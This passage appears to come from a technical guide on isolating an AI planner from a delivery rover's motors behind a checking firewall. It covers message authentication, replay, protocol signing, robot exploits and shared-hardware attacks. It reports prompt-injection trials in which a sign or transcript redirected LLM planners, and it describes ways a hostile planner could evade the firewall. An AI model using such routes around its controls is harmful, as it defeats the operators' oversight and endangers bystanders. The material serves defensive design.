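A serial cable delivers a stream of bytes, so the firewall also has to find where each message starts. Otherwise, a single lost byte would shift every later message. Each 32-byte message from the rover's planner takes 0.32 milliseconds to arrive and is followed by more than 9 milliseconds of silence, which the firewall can treat as the boundary. If the planner never pauses, the only effect is that the firewall drops the planner's messages.

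Checking the tag early keeps messages from senders without the key away from the rest of the code. A hostile planner has the key, so steps 3 to 6 have to withstand malicious messages with valid tags.

The firewall builds a new motor command in step 7 because forwarding the planner's bytes could pass corrupted data to the next component. Lefeuvre and colleagues found this kind of failure in curl, a program that transfers data over networks. An isolated library gave curl a corrupted address and length, and curl passed them unchecked to its encryption library. The encryption library crashed, although it had no direct contact with the isolated one.

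The watchdog restarts only in step 7. If it restarted whenever bytes arrived, a stream of junk would count as a sign that the planner was working.

The code that handles refusals needs as much care as the code that handles approvals. Lefeuvre and colleagues found that about 42% of the crashes in their study needed more than one altered value. Often one value sent the program into its error-handling code, and another caused the crash there. They recommend copying and checking data as soon as it crosses the boundary, even before acting on an error code. If the rover's firewall logs refused messages, the logging code receives the input that failed the checks.

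### Messages that change after the check

The firewall copies each command before checking it to avoid an error called check-then-use. If the planner and the firewall share memory, the planner can write 1.2 m/s, wait for the firewall to check it, and replace it with 4 m/s before the firewall sends it on. The gap between checking and sending may last only a microsecond, but a planner that changes the number at a random moment in each 10-millisecond period will hit a gap that short about once every 100 seconds.

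The planner can still change the message while the firewall is making its private copy. This does no harm, because the firewall checks the copy, and a mixture of two versions will almost certainly have the wrong tag. The danger is that the firewall might read the original again. A programmer can cause this by using the wrong variable, and a C compiler can add a second read unless the programmer marks the shared memory as liable to change.

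Errors of this kind occur even in software that specialists built to contain attackers. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (2025) describes tests of the heap sandbox in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. The sandbox is meant to confine an attacker who can already write to the memory inside it. The researchers corrupted data where trusted code reads from that memory and found 19 security bugs, including double fetches, in which trusted code reads the same untrusted value twice. According to the paper, existing test tools were unsuited to this boundary because they focus on the code that first receives outside input.

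Moving the firewall to a microcontroller removes the memory it shares with the planner, but the same error can still occur inside the chip, because the serial port's hardware may write the next message into the buffer while the firewall is still checking the previous one. The firewall should therefore make its private copy there too.

Locks in shared memory are also risky. Programs use them to take turns with shared data, but a hostile program can corrupt the lock. Lefeuvre and colleagues found such a flaw in the web server Nginx, where a more privileged master process releases the locks of workers that have crashed. A worker controlled by an attacker could corrupt its lock and then crash, causing the master to write to a memory address the attacker chose. The flaw was hard to exploit and had existed for about ten years.

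### How common are interface bugs?

Lefeuvre and colleagues carried out the largest count among these studies. Their tool, ConfFuzz, simulates a hostile component by altering the data that crosses a boundary and checking for crashes on the other side. They tested 25 applications in 39 arrangements of trusted and untrusted parts. ConfFuzz found 629 distinct bugs, and only three arrangements had none.

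In eight of the arrangements, an untrusted program called a trusted component, as the planner calls the firewall. These eight had 250 bugs in total, and each had at least one that let the caller read memory at an address of its choice. In one, researchers had isolated the encryption keys of OpenSSL, a widely used security library, behind a function that encrypts data. The caller told the function where to find the data, so it could give the location of the key instead.

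Lefeuvre and colleagues found almost no correlation between the number of functions in an interface and the number of bugs. The Apache web server's interface for add-on modules had 71 bugs, although it has only one function. That function passes a structure with more than 75 fields, most of them pointers. When the researchers moved the boundary to a library inside the module, which exchanges simpler data through four functions, the count fell to 13. Limiting a rover's interface to a single command would likewise not make it safer if that command carried a complex structure.

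A fixed length helps only if the receiving code checks it. ConfFuzz also exposed an old flaw in sudo, a program that gives users administrative rights. Its password check read and overwrote the ninth character of every password, even when the password had fewer than nine characters.

These counts probably overstate the danger for a purpose-built firewall, because most of the tested programs were never designed to face a hostile component. The tool also missed some bugs, because it looked for crashes, exercised only part of many interfaces, and didn't test for check-then-use errors or leaks of secret data. It wouldn't catch a planner that proposes a legal but harmful speed, since that causes no crash. In classifying interface bugs, Hu and colleagues also distinguish between numbers outside the permitted range, which a program can detect, and wrong numbers inside it, which it can't.

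Many tools for isolating software leave interface safety to their users. *SoK* (2024), a survey of such tools, calls it "a widespread misconception" that interface safety is a separate problem. It points out that tools could restrict the types of data that cross a boundary, force programmers to write checks and enforce the order of calls.

Builders who ask a language model to write the checks should make sure it puts them on the trusted side. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5 an interface bug in Apache to fix without telling it which side was trusted. In five of ten runs, it put the fix inside the untrusted component, which is like putting the rover's speed limit in the planner. When they supplied the trust relationships and an analysis of the crash, it put the fix in the right place in all ten runs. They tried only one bug, and newer models may do better, but the mistake is easy to miss because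 the program stops crashing either way.

### The message checks on the HACMS aircraft

On the HACMS research quadcopter, the camera software ran on Linux in its own virtual machine. Rockwell Collins reports that this virtual machine could send the rest of the system only bounding boxes, the rectangles that mark objects in the picture. An attacker who took over the camera software could send false rectangles but not flight commands.

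Commands from the ground to the Little Bird helicopter passed through a series of components. The first checked that each message came from an authenticated ground station. The next checked whether the station had authority for that type of command, under a NATO protocol with five levels. Level 3 covers the camera, level 4 covers navigation in flight, and level 5 adds launch and recovery. Cofer and colleagues used an automatic proof tool on a model of the design to verify that the helicopter would enforce these levels. Boeing wrote both components in Ivory, a programming language that prevents common memory errors such as writing past the end of an array.

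These checks establish who sent a command and whether its form and type are permitted. Boeing also added one check on where a command would take the helicopter, using a geofence, a rectangle on the map that the helicopter had to stay inside. When a ground station uploaded a route that left the rectangle, the software rejected it.

The route check was not enough, because the helicopter could also follow its camera's target or take headings and speeds directly from the ground, without an uploaded route. Boeing's software therefore also monitored the helicopter's position and velocity in flight. If the helicopter was about to cross the boundary, the software made it circle inside the rectangle.

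### Low-level commands or goals?

The builders also have to decide how much each command should cover. The rover's planner could send a speed and a turn rate 100 times a second, or it could send a destination once and leave the driving to the trusted side.

A goal such as "go to number 14" is easy to encode, but to check it the firewall would need a map, a route and a way to detect people on the pavement. The trusted side would also have to do the driving. Much of the planner would then move into the trusted computing base.

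*Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (Eslami and Yu, 2025) proposes an intermediate level for cars. An AI agent suggests a lane change, a following distance or a preferred route, and a separate rule-based check examines the suggestion before it reaches the car's conventional control software. The check covers possible collisions, limits on acceleration, the shape of the road and traffic rules. The design is conceptual, with no tested prototype, and the check itself needs reliable data about the road and other vehicles.

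Eslami and Yu also want the check to be stateless, meaning that it remembers nothing between proposals. That makes it easier to analyse, but the rover's firewall cannot be fully stateless because it has to remember the last sequence number.

Very low-level commands are also hard to check. If the planner sent motor voltages, the firewall would need a model of the motors, the load and the slope to work out the resulting speed. Nesti and colleagues had this problem with their pendulum, where judging a voltage properly would have required simulating one step ahead. The simplest choice is usually to express commands in the same quantity as the safety rule, which for the rover is speed.

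A firewall that received destinations could refuse any address that isn't on the day's delivery list. Checking speeds alone can't prevent a wrong delivery, because a series of legal speeds can take a parcel anywhere. The builders could add a location check without moving the driving into the firewall, by comparing the rover's position with a permitted area, much as Boeing did with the geofence.

### What the firewall sends back

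The planner needs the firewall to send it wheel speeds, distances and the outcome of each proposal. If the firewall rejects a command without giving a reason, the planner may keep repeating it while the rover stands still. A code for "too close to an obstacle" would let the planner slow the rover or turn it away, and a code for "wrong version" would show engineers that someone had updated only the planner or only the firewall.

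In Eslami and Yu's design, the check can approve a proposal, send it back for revision or substitute a more cautious action. Substitution keeps the vehicle moving, but it can hide faults. Suppose a bug turns a proposed 0.15 m/s into 15 m/s. A firewall that reduces every excessive speed to the 1.5 m/s limit would drive the rover at ten times the intended speed, whereas one that refuses the command would stop it.

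The return channel can be safer than the command channel because data flows only out of the firewall. In the three arrangements where ConfFuzz found no bugs, the trusted program sent data to the untrusted one and used nothing that came back. The firewall can do the same by writing its status to shared memory and never reading it back.

The firewall should also never wait for the planner to acknowledge a message. Rockwell Collins describes how a malicious component could block a caller indefinitely by never returning from a remote call. The HACMS team avoided this by putting a small intermediary between the two components to send notifications without waiting for an answer.

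Status messages can accidentally leak secrets. If the firewall reuses memory for a reply and fills only some of it, the remaining bytes may still contain part of a key. Lefeuvre and colleagues therefore recommend setting that memory to zero first, including the unused bytes that compilers insert between fields.

Reasons for refusal also reveal the limits to an adversary, but withholding them gives little protection. A hostile planner can find the speed limit by binary search, which takes 16 proposals for a two-byte field. It doesn't need a reply, since it can tell from the wheel speeds whether a command took effect.

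The firewall can therefore return a reason when it refuses a properly authenticated command. It should give the same answer to every message that fails the tag check, or no answer at all, so that a forger can't learn which part was wrong.

The planner can find the limits anyway, so they have to remain safe when it drives exactly at them. If the rover's distance sensor can read 5 cm too far, the firewall should subtract 5 cm from every reading before it calculates whether the rover can still stop.

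## What does a signature on a command prove?

A valid authentication tag on one of the rover's commands shows that the message came from someone who holds the right key and that nobody altered it on the way. It doesn't show that the command is sensible, or that the planner was still under its owner's control when it sent the command.

### Shared keys and key pairs

The rover's tag is a message authentication code (MAC). From the shared secret key K, the planner computes

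tag = MAC(K, message)

over the 16 bytes in front of the tag. The firewall repeats the calculation and compares the results. Without K, nobody can feasibly work out the tag for a new message, even after collecting thousands of tagged ones.

With a digital signature, the sender signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not produce one. If the firewall stores only the public key, an intruder who copies its entire memory still can't sign a command. With a MAC, every device that can check a tag can also make one. If the builders give K to a data logger to verify the commands it records, the logger can issue commands too.

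The main drawback of signatures is their length. Ed25519, a common scheme, produces 64 bytes, twice the rover's whole message, and schemes designed to withstand quantum computers produce far more. In *Post-quantum authentication for MAVLink C2*, a forum thread about drone commands, one poster calls a 4-kilobyte signature on every message untenable for most uses. On the rover's serial cable, 4,000 bytes would take 40 milliseconds to arrive, or four command periods. A developer in the thread also reports that signing one command with a quantum-resistant scheme took 509 microseconds, while a MAC took 1.1. Builders can use MACs for frequent commands and keep signatures for rare messages, such as a new mission.

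### Old messages with valid tags

Suppose someone with access to the link records a genuine command for 1.5 m/s on an empty pavement and sends it again outside a school. The tag on this replay is still correct because the message hasn't changed, so the firewall needs a way to tell a new message from an old one.

The firewall can detect a simple replay from the rover's sequence number, because the replayed command's number is no higher than the last one accepted, but it can't detect a delay this way. An attacker who intercepts a command before it arrives can release it a minute later, and if no newer command has got through, its number is still the highest. The firewall can detect the delay from the time field, provided that the clocks on both sides agree.

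Neither field protects the rover across a restart. The time counts milliseconds since start-up, and the firewall may forget the last sequence number when it loses power. A message recorded five seconds after yesterday's start could then look fresh five seconds after today's. The remedy is a nonce, a number that the firewall uses only once. At each start, the firewall sends the planner a new random number N, and both sides include it in the calculation:

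tag = MAC(K, N followed by the message)

Yesterday's recordings now fail the check, and the message has not become longer. This works only if N is new each time, because a microcontroller that generates the same "random" number at every start accepts the same recordings every day.

The builders should also use a different key in each direction. Otherwise an attacker could send one of the firewall's own status messages back to it with a valid tag.

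### Whoever controls the planner's side can sign

None of this helps against a planner that has gone wrong. If a poster in front of the camera causes the planner to propose a bad command, the planner's software tags that command like any other. An attacker with root access can read K from the computer's memory and tag any command.

The builders could keep the key K in a secure chip that computes tags but never releases K. An attacker then can't copy K and keep using it after losing access to the computer, but while they have access, they can get the chip to produce a valid tag for any command. A tag on the planner's commands therefore gives almost no protection against a faulty or manipulated planner, a planner looking for a way around the check, or an attacker with root access.

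The tag protects against everyone else on the link. Suppose the rover's parcel locker has its own computer on the same bus as the planner. An attacker who takes over the locker can write to the bus, but can't send proposals in the planner's name without K. The same applies to a radio link, an office network or a ROS 2 topic that many programs can publish to.

Only the planner's side can write to a private channel, such as an unnamed socket pair, a one-way buffer that a hypervisor controls, or a serial cable with a single device at each end. The kernel, the hypervisor or the wiring therefore already establishes where a message came from. A tag might still reveal that someone has tapped the cable or that a technician has plugged in the wrong device. But somebody has to install the keys and replace them after repairs, and the rover won't move if they don't match. On a short cable inside a locked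 case, a four-byte checksum to catch errors from electrical noise would work nearly as well.

A tag can be more useful between the firewall and the motors. In the earlier example of the shared motor bus, the planner could send 4 m/s straight to the motors. If the motor controllers obey only commands tagged with a key they share with the firewall, the planner can still write to the bus but can't turn the wheels that way. Root access on the planner's computer doesn't change this, because the key was never on that computer. Separate wiring is simpler than tagging, doesn't depend on the motor controllers' software and keeps the planner from flooding the bus.

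### How long does guessing take?

An attacker without the key can guess. For a tag of n bits, a random guess is right once in 2ⁿ attempts on average, so at r attempts a second the average wait is 2ⁿ/r seconds. At 100 attempts a second, and with no lockout after wrong guesses, that gives:

| Tag length | Average time to a correct guess |
|---|---|
| 24 bits | 47 hours |
| 32 bits | 497 days |
| 48 bits | 89,000 years |
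| 128 bits (the rover's tag) | About 10²⁹ years |

These are averages, and an attacker may succeed sooner. A 24-bit tag has about a 2% chance of being guessed in the first hour. An attacker who tries 32-bit tags on a thousand rovers at once will get a command accepted by one of them about every 12 hours. The time also depends on how many messages the firewall checks each second. The rover's serial cable can carry about 3,000 messages a second, and if the firewall checked all of them, a 24-bit tag would last an hour and a half on average.

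A lockout slows guessing, but it also lets anyone who can write to the link stop the rover by sending a few bad tags. The rover has this weakness even without a lockout, because its fallback controller brakes after any invalid message. A tag protects the content of commands but can't guarantee that they arrive.

One correct guess gets one message past the tag check. If that message arrives on the planner's link, the firewall would still refuse a speed above 1.5 m/s. A short tag is riskier on the link between the firewall and the motors because there may be no later check.

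A programming mistake can make even a long tag easy to guess. If the firewall compares tags byte by byte and stops at the first wrong byte, its response time can reveal how many bytes were right. The attacker can then find a 16-byte tag one byte at a time, which takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, or 41 seconds at 100 a second. Cryptographic libraries provide comparison functions that take the same time however many bytes match.

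### Why safety checksums don't stop forgery

Factories have sent safety commands over shared networks for decades, using protocols such as PROFIsafe and CIP Safety. The designers of these protocols treat the network as a "black channel", a link that may corrupt, lose, repeat, delay or misdirect any message. The devices at each end detect these errors, typically using a sequence number, a time limit, a connection identifier and a checksum. This lets an emergency stop button share a cable with ordinary traffic.

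This looks much like the rover's message, but its checksum doesn't protect against tampering on an untrusted link. The checksum is a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), which anyone can compute because it needs no secret key. A good 24-bit CRC misses only about one in 16.8 million messages corrupted by random noise, but it can't detect a change made by someone who alters the speed and then recomputes the checksum.

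Mixing a secret starting value into the checksum doesn't fix this. Write C(m) for the checksum of a message m, and let d mark the bits that an attacker wants to flip. For messages of the same length,

C(m ⊕ d) = C(m) ⊕ L(d),

where ⊕ flips the marked bits and L(d) depends only on d. The attacker can calculate L(d) and correct the old checksum without learning the starting value. A MAC has no such pattern.

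The other safeguards fail in the same way. A sequence number reveals when a faulty switch has delivered a message twice, but an attacker who can read the current number can write the next one. The protocols work as intended, because their designers were guarding against noise and broken equipment. Their international standard, IEC 61784-3, leaves deliberate attacks to separate security measures. Builders who must use such a protocol on a link that attackers can reach should wrap its messages in authenticated ones.

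### MAVLink 2, ROS 2 and AUTOSAR SecOC

Many drones use the MAVLink protocol to exchange commands with ground stations and onboard computers. According to MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, version 2 can add 13 bytes to each message: a link number, a 48-bit time in units of 10 microseconds, and a 48-bit tag. MAVLink's term for the tag is "signature", but it is a MAC. The sender puts the 32-byte secret key in front of the message, hashes the result with SHA-256 and keeps the first 48 bits. The receiver rejects a message if its tag is wrong, or if its time is earlier than that of the last message from the same source or more than a minute behind the receiver's clock.

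A 48-bit tag is long enough to resist guessing over a radio link, but an attacker might guess the key instead. MAVLink lets operators derive the key from a typed phrase. An attacker who records one signed message can try phrases on their own computer, where no firewall limits the rate. At a million attempts a second, trying ten million common passwords takes ten seconds. A randomly generated key avoids this problem.

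PX4 is a widely used open-source autopilot. According to its *MAVLink Message Signing*, the ground station, the autopilot and any companion computer, camera or gimbal that communicates with them share one signing key. Any device that holds the key can sign as any other device. A drone's AI planner would often run on the companion computer, so an attacker who took over that computer could sign commands as the ground station.

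Signing is also off until someone installs a key, and until then PX4 accepts every message. The US National Vulnerability Database published this as a vulnerability in March 2026. *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026) warns that without signing, anyone who can reach the MAVLink interface can send any message, including one that opens an interactive command line. The entry lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and gives signing as PX4's remedy.

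PX4 reworked signing in version 1.18 to follow the MAVLink specification. The autopilot now rejects key changes while the vehicle is armed, and changing an existing key requires a message signed with the current one. But it accepts the first key in an unsigned message on any link, so a stranger may install one before the owner does. It also still accepts unsigned heartbeat and radio-status messages.

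Replay protection can weaken after a power cut. Until a drone gets the current time, it relies on the time it last saved. PX4 saves the time when someone installs a key and during an orderly shutdown, but most owners just pull out the battery, so the saved time may be months old after a restart. Under MAVLink's rules, a drone with no other source of time could then accept a replayed command that was recorded during those months.

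ROS 2 security identifies senders more precisely. Each enclave, the unit to which ROS 2 assigns security files, has its own private key and a certificate that links the key to a name. The robot's owner also signs a list of the topics that each enclave may use. When two programs connect, they prove their identities with digital signatures and agree on new secret keys. They use these keys to protect ordinary messages with 128-bit MACs. The planner can't sign as the firewall unless it obtains the firewall's keys. If the two run on the same computer, an attacker with root access can read the keys of both.

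Even these MACs have the data logger's problem. A publisher shares its message key with every subscriber, so any subscriber could forge messages in the publisher's name. The underlying standard has an option to prevent this by adding a tag for each receiver, but it makes messages longer.

AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers, standardises the software in cars' control units. Its Secure Onboard Communication module, SecOC, adds a MAC and a freshness value to messages between those units. A message on a classic CAN bus holds only 8 bytes of data, so one standard profile sends just 24 bits of the MAC and the last 8 bits of the freshness counter, which together take up half the message. The receiver reconstructs the rest of the counter from the last value it saw.

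An attacker can guess a 24-bit tag after 47 hours, and a car may spend years on the road. But a correct guess gets only one message accepted, and the next genuine message usually replaces it within a fraction of a second. A short tag is less suitable for a message that has a lasting effect by itself, such as one that opens a lock.

| | MAVLink 2 signing | ROS 2 security | AUTOSAR SecOC |
|---|---|---|---|
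| **Tag** | 48 bits | 128 bits | Often 24 bits |
| **Keys** | One shared key in PX4 | A key pair for each enclave, then fresh shared keys | Shared keys between control units |
| **Freshness** | Time, which must keep increasing | Fresh keys for each connection and message numbers | Counter or time, partly sent |
| **In use** | Only after someone installs a key | Off by default | On the messages the carmaker selects |
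| **An attacker who controls the planner can sign as** | Any device with the same key | Any enclave whose private key they can read | Any unit whose key the planner's computer holds |

For the rover, SecOC suits the link between the firewall and the motors, where the planner never needs a key. Some automotive chips can mark a stored key as usable only for checking, so a motor controller can verify the firewall's commands but can't forge them.

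### UniPwn and the key in every robot

All of these schemes fail if the key isn't secret. In September 2025 security researchers Makris and Finisterre published UniPwn, a set of weaknesses that together let an attacker within Bluetooth range take over robots made by the Chinese company Unitree (*Unitree Robot BLE Service Command Injection Analysis*, 2025). IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) lists the affected models as the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1.

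The robots receive their Wi-Fi settings from the owner's phone in encrypted Bluetooth messages. They treat anyone who can correctly encrypt a certain fixed word as an authorised user. This test would be reasonable if only the owner had the key, but *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025), written by the two discoverers and a colleague, reports that all units share the same hard-coded keys. Makris had published the keys that July, so anyone could pass the test from then on.

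*Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025), a separate study of the Go2, found the key in Unitree's phone app. The opening message was identical for every robot and every session, so replaying a recording of it would have worked as well as having the key. A nonce prevents this kind of replay.

The second weakness made the first much worse, because the robot treated part of the Wi-Fi settings as program code and ran it with root access. A better key would have kept strangers out, but anyone with a legitimate key could still have taken over the whole robot. A firewall that accepts only numbers within fixed ranges doesn't have the second weakness.

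According to IEEE Spectrum, Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped replying in July. They warned that an infected robot could scan for others nearby and infect them automatically. On 29 September Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

The obvious fix is to give each robot its own key, but that key still has to stay secret. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE, One Starts Over Bluetooth* (2026) reports on an attack that relied on Unitree's cloud service, which until July 2026 didn't properly check whether an account requesting a robot's key owned that robot. *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), published by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a related flaw in the same model, a fixed key in a file that every program on the robot can read. On a rover with that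 flaw, the parcel locker's software could sign commands as the planner.

The rover's builders should generate a separate random key for each machine at the factory, so that a thief who takes one rover apart gets the keys to that rover only. They should store each key where only the program that needs it can read it, keep it out of logs and phone apps, and have a way to replace it.

### A mission that the planner can't sign

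Even if the builders protect the signing key well, the planner can still sign its own commands. For decisions more important than setting a speed, the builders can keep the signing key off the robot. An operator signs a mission, the robot checks the signature with a public key, and the planner can only propose ways to carry out the mission.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a system of this kind for robots controlled by language models. The signed mission identifies the robot, the task and the person who issued it. It lists the permitted actions, objects and regions, along with numerical limits and conditions that must hold. It also contains an expiry time, a nonce, a version number and rules for extra approval, such as requiring a supervisor's signature before the robot enters a restricted area.

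A signature covers an exact sequence of bytes, so a mission, like the rover's commands, must have only one valid encoding. The operator's plain-language request stays on record to explain the mission, but the robot enforces only the structured fields.

Two separate gates examine each proposed action. The authorization gate checks whether the mission permits it, and the safety gate checks whether it is physically safe in the robot's current state. The robot acts only if both accept:

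execute = authorized AND safe

The main example is a hospital robot. An operator signs a mission to take a package of medicine from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30, using the public corridor. On the way, the robot's camera captures a printed notice that Station 101 is closed and all packages should go to Station 103. The planner treats the notice as true and proposes delivering the package to Station 103.

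The safety gate passes the command because the route is clear and the speed is normal. The authorization gate confirms that the signature is valid, the mission hasn't expired and the robot is the right one. It then rejects the command because the destination is Station 103, while the signed mission specifies Station 101. If Station 101 is closed, the operator can sign a new mission for Station 103. The robot doesn't have to decide whether the notice is genuine, because text from a camera can't change the destination.

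The planner in this example openly proposes Station 103, but a hostile planner could declare Station 101 and then steer towards 103. Chepuri and Srivastava exclude this by assuming that each declared action accurately represents its physical effect. The rover's commands contain no destination, so its firewall would need a location check like Boeing's geofence. The check would use the signed region as the permitted area and a position sensor whose readings the planner can't falsify.

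The signature adds little running time. The robot can verify it once, when the mission starts, and keep the verified fields in protected memory. After that, most checks are simple comparisons with a list or a limit.

The proofs in *AuthGuard-R* show that a planner can't give itself more authority than the operator signed for. The central result has the form

P(bypass) ≤ P(forged signature) + P(hash collision),

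where a hash collision means that two different missions produce the same short digest, so that one signature would fit both. With modern cryptography both terms are negligible. But the proof assumes that the gate's code decides correctly whether an action falls within the mission, and that is where an ordinary programming error would do its damage. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't have the operator's key, can't alter the gate, the clock or the position estimate, and can't send commands to the motors from behind the gate. In other words, complete mediation has to hold before the signature is worth anything.

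Replay protection similarly assumes that the robot's record of completed missions is up to date. If a crash or an attacker restores an older copy of that record, a finished mission can become valid again. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest using a hardware counter that can only increase, or keeping a copy of the record on a trusted outside machine.

The tests used a prototype of about 1,800 lines of Python, with two small language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, as planners. Each of the 240 trials used text from an untrusted source, such as a sign or a speech transcript, to try to change the signed mission. The planners followed the injected text in 109 trials (23 of 120 for Haiku and 86 of 120 for Qwen), and the authorization gate refused all 109 resulting actions. Haiku resisted most kinds of change but followed 17 of 20 attempts to swap the object it was supposed to carry.

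The planners' results are more informative than the gate's because they show how much resistance to injected text varies between models, and even between kinds of request to the same model. The gate's perfect score is less surprising, since a program that compares a destination with a signed list should refuse a destination that isn't on it. The gate also accepted every permitted action, but the test included only seven, which is thin evidence that it lets legitimate work through. The test used no physical robot or simulator, and Chepuri and Srivastava call the results preliminary.

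A signed mission can still omit a condition its writers intended. In one early failure, the mission was supposed to allow the robot to return to base only when its battery was low, but nobody had encoded that condition. The gate correctly enforced the mission as written and accepted the planner's proposal to return. After the writers added the condition, the gate refused the same action.

A language model may also draft the structured mission from the operator's request, which brings an untrusted component back into the process. The design requires that the draft pass fixed checks and that the operator confirm it before it is signed. A hurried operator might still confirm a region that is far too large, and the signature on that mission would be valid.

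## What still connects the two sides through shared hardware?

Two programs on one chip affect each other even without exchanging messages that the firewall can check, because they use the same main memory, power supply and often caches. The rover's planner could load these shared parts so heavily that the firewall's check finishes too late. It might also work out a secret key from small differences in timing. In the worst case, it could remove the speed limit by changing the firewall's stored data.

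### Competition for memory

A processor core keeps recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip. Each core usually has its own cache and shares a larger one with the other cores. When the planner reads a lot of data, it can push the firewall's data out of the shared cache. The firewall must then fetch that data from main memory, which takes much longer, and its requests may wait behind the planner's.

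Untrusted software can crash a drone through shared hardware even when it has a processor core to itself. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems*, built a small drone around a four-core Raspberry Pi 3. The untrusted flight software ran on one core in a container, which is a group of processes that Linux confines with its own permissions and resource limits. A trusted safety controller ran outside the container. In one attack, a program in the container repeatedly swept through a large array in memory. The drone began to drift and soon crashed, although the program never touched the trusted controller's data. No other process was running in the container, so the trusted controller must have been flying the drone during the attack.

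Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*, explain why such attacks work so well. Main memory is divided into banks that can work in parallel, but each bank can have only one row of data open at a time. Closing one row and opening another takes about 60 nanoseconds. If every request needs a different row of the same bank, the memory delivers one 64-byte block in that time:

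64 bytes / 60 ns ≈ 1,067 MB/s

The team measured 945 MB/s in this worst case on a Raspberry Pi 5, whose memory has a peak rate of 17.1 GB/s. On NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin, a computer often used in robots, they measured 1,042 MB/s, about half a percent of its memory's peak rate. Newer memory is faster mainly because it has more banks, and the speed of a single bank has hardly improved.

An attacker can therefore do the most harm by concentrating on one bank. On the Raspberry Pi 5, three cores wrote to a single bank while a test program on the fourth core read through a large array. The test program took 88 times as long as it did alone, although the three cores together wrote less than 440 MB/s. When they spread their requests over all the banks, they used more bandwidth but slowed the test program less. The test program was especially vulnerable because most of its reads went to main memory,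 but image-processing programs also slowed down severely. The rover's speed check might slow down much less, since its few hundred lines of code and handful of numbers can fit in a cache.

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose the firewall's check takes 0.5 ms when it runs alone and has to finish within 2 ms. If contention slows it fivefold, it takes

5 × 0.5 ms = 2.5 ms

and misses the deadline. The check can tolerate a slowdown of up to four times. A slowdown of 88 times would stretch it to 44 ms, more than four of the rover's command periods.

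If the motor controllers stop the wheels when no approved command arrives in time, a planner that causes such delays can only stop the rover. If the controllers keep following the last command, the rover travels up to 6.6 cm in those 44 ms without a new check.

Graphics processors and other accelerators have the same problem. Nesti and colleagues note that accelerators reduce a neural network's average running time but make individual delays much more variable, especially when several networks share one accelerator. The firewall's speed and distance rules don't need an accelerator, but if the firewall needs a neural network to detect people, it should have its own.

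### Cache partitions and memory budgets

Builders can reserve part of the shared cache for the firewall so that the planner can't push the firewall's data out. This doesn't help with data that was never in the cache, so they also need to limit how often the planner uses main memory.

The best-known tool for this is MemGuard, a Linux kernel module that gives each core a budget of memory accesses per period. Processor counters track the accesses, and a core that uses up its budget has to wait for the next period. When Chen, Feng and colleagues repeated their attack with MemGuard on, the drone wobbled briefly and then steadied. They had set the budget high enough for the untrusted flight software to run normally.

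Shorter periods give finer control but interrupt the processor more often. Earlier studies reported that with a period of 32 microseconds, MemGuard made even a program that stayed within its budget take 1.79 times as long. Chen, Yun and Mancuso (2026), in *Revisiting MemGuard Overhead*, traced most of this slowdown to the test program, which happened to run on the one core that handled the timer for all the others. With a newer version, in which each core has its own timer, the figure fell to 1.09.

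According to *ETM2* (2026), a paper on another memory regulator, MemGuard typically uses a period of 1 ms, which still allows short bursts of heavy traffic. The harm a burst can do depends on the budget. A budget of 53 MB/s allows 53,000 bytes per millisecond, or about 830 blocks. If each block takes 60 nanoseconds, they could occupy one bank for about 50 microseconds. With ten times the budget, a burst could occupy the bank for about 500 microseconds, which is how long the firewall's whole check takes in the illustration.

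Sullivan and colleagues simulated a four-core chip in which attackers on three cores, without limits, slowed a test program on the fourth by up to 6.2 times. To keep the slowdown to about 1.1 times, the researchers had to partition the shared cache and restrict the three attacking cores to a combined 53 MB/s. A planner could hardly work under that limit, since uncompressed full-HD colour video at 30 frames a second takes about 187 MB/s.

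The limit had to be this low because it applied to total traffic, all of which might reach one bank. Sullivan and colleagues therefore designed a circuit that counts accesses to each bank separately. They have tested it only in simulation, where ordinary programs on the restricted cores ran on average 5.74 times as fast as under the single limit, and the protected program's slowdown never exceeded 1.13 times. The circuit would add less than half a percent to the chip's area, but builders can't add it to a chip they have already bought.

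On the rover, the planner's own Linux must not enforce the limit, because an attacker with root access could remove the MemGuard module. The hypervisor can enforce it instead, as CLARE does. Another regulator, MemPol, runs on a separate processor that reads each core's counters and halts any core that has exceeded its budget. A core can still exceed its budget between two readings. The graphics processor and the camera access memory directly, which the cores' counters don't record, so builders also have to limit those devices by other means.

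### Leaks between virtual machines

A shared cache can also leak information. If the planner fills the cache with its own data and later reads that data back, slow reads show which parts of the cache another program has used since. When the firewall's memory accesses depend on a secret key, these delays can reveal something about the key.

Speculative execution creates further leaks. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions a program will run next and starts on them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues showed in *Spectre Attacks* (2018) that the discarded work can leave measurable traces. An attacker who influences the guesses can make another program access its own secrets in ways it would not in normal execution, and then read the traces.

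In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack of this kind that crosses the boundary of a virtual machine. It affects systems that combine KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, with QEMU, a program outside the virtual machine that imitates hardware devices for it. According to the abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*, the attack read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes a second on an AMD Zen 4 processor and exposed disk-encryption keys. At that rate, copying a 32-byte key takes one second, but reading a gigabyte would take about a year, so the attacker first has to find the key's location.

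The Linux kernel's documentation, *VMSCAPE*, lists the affected processors:

- AMD's Zen series
- Hygon's family 0x18
- Intel's Skylake and Cascade Lake generations and many from Alder Lake onwards, depending on the model

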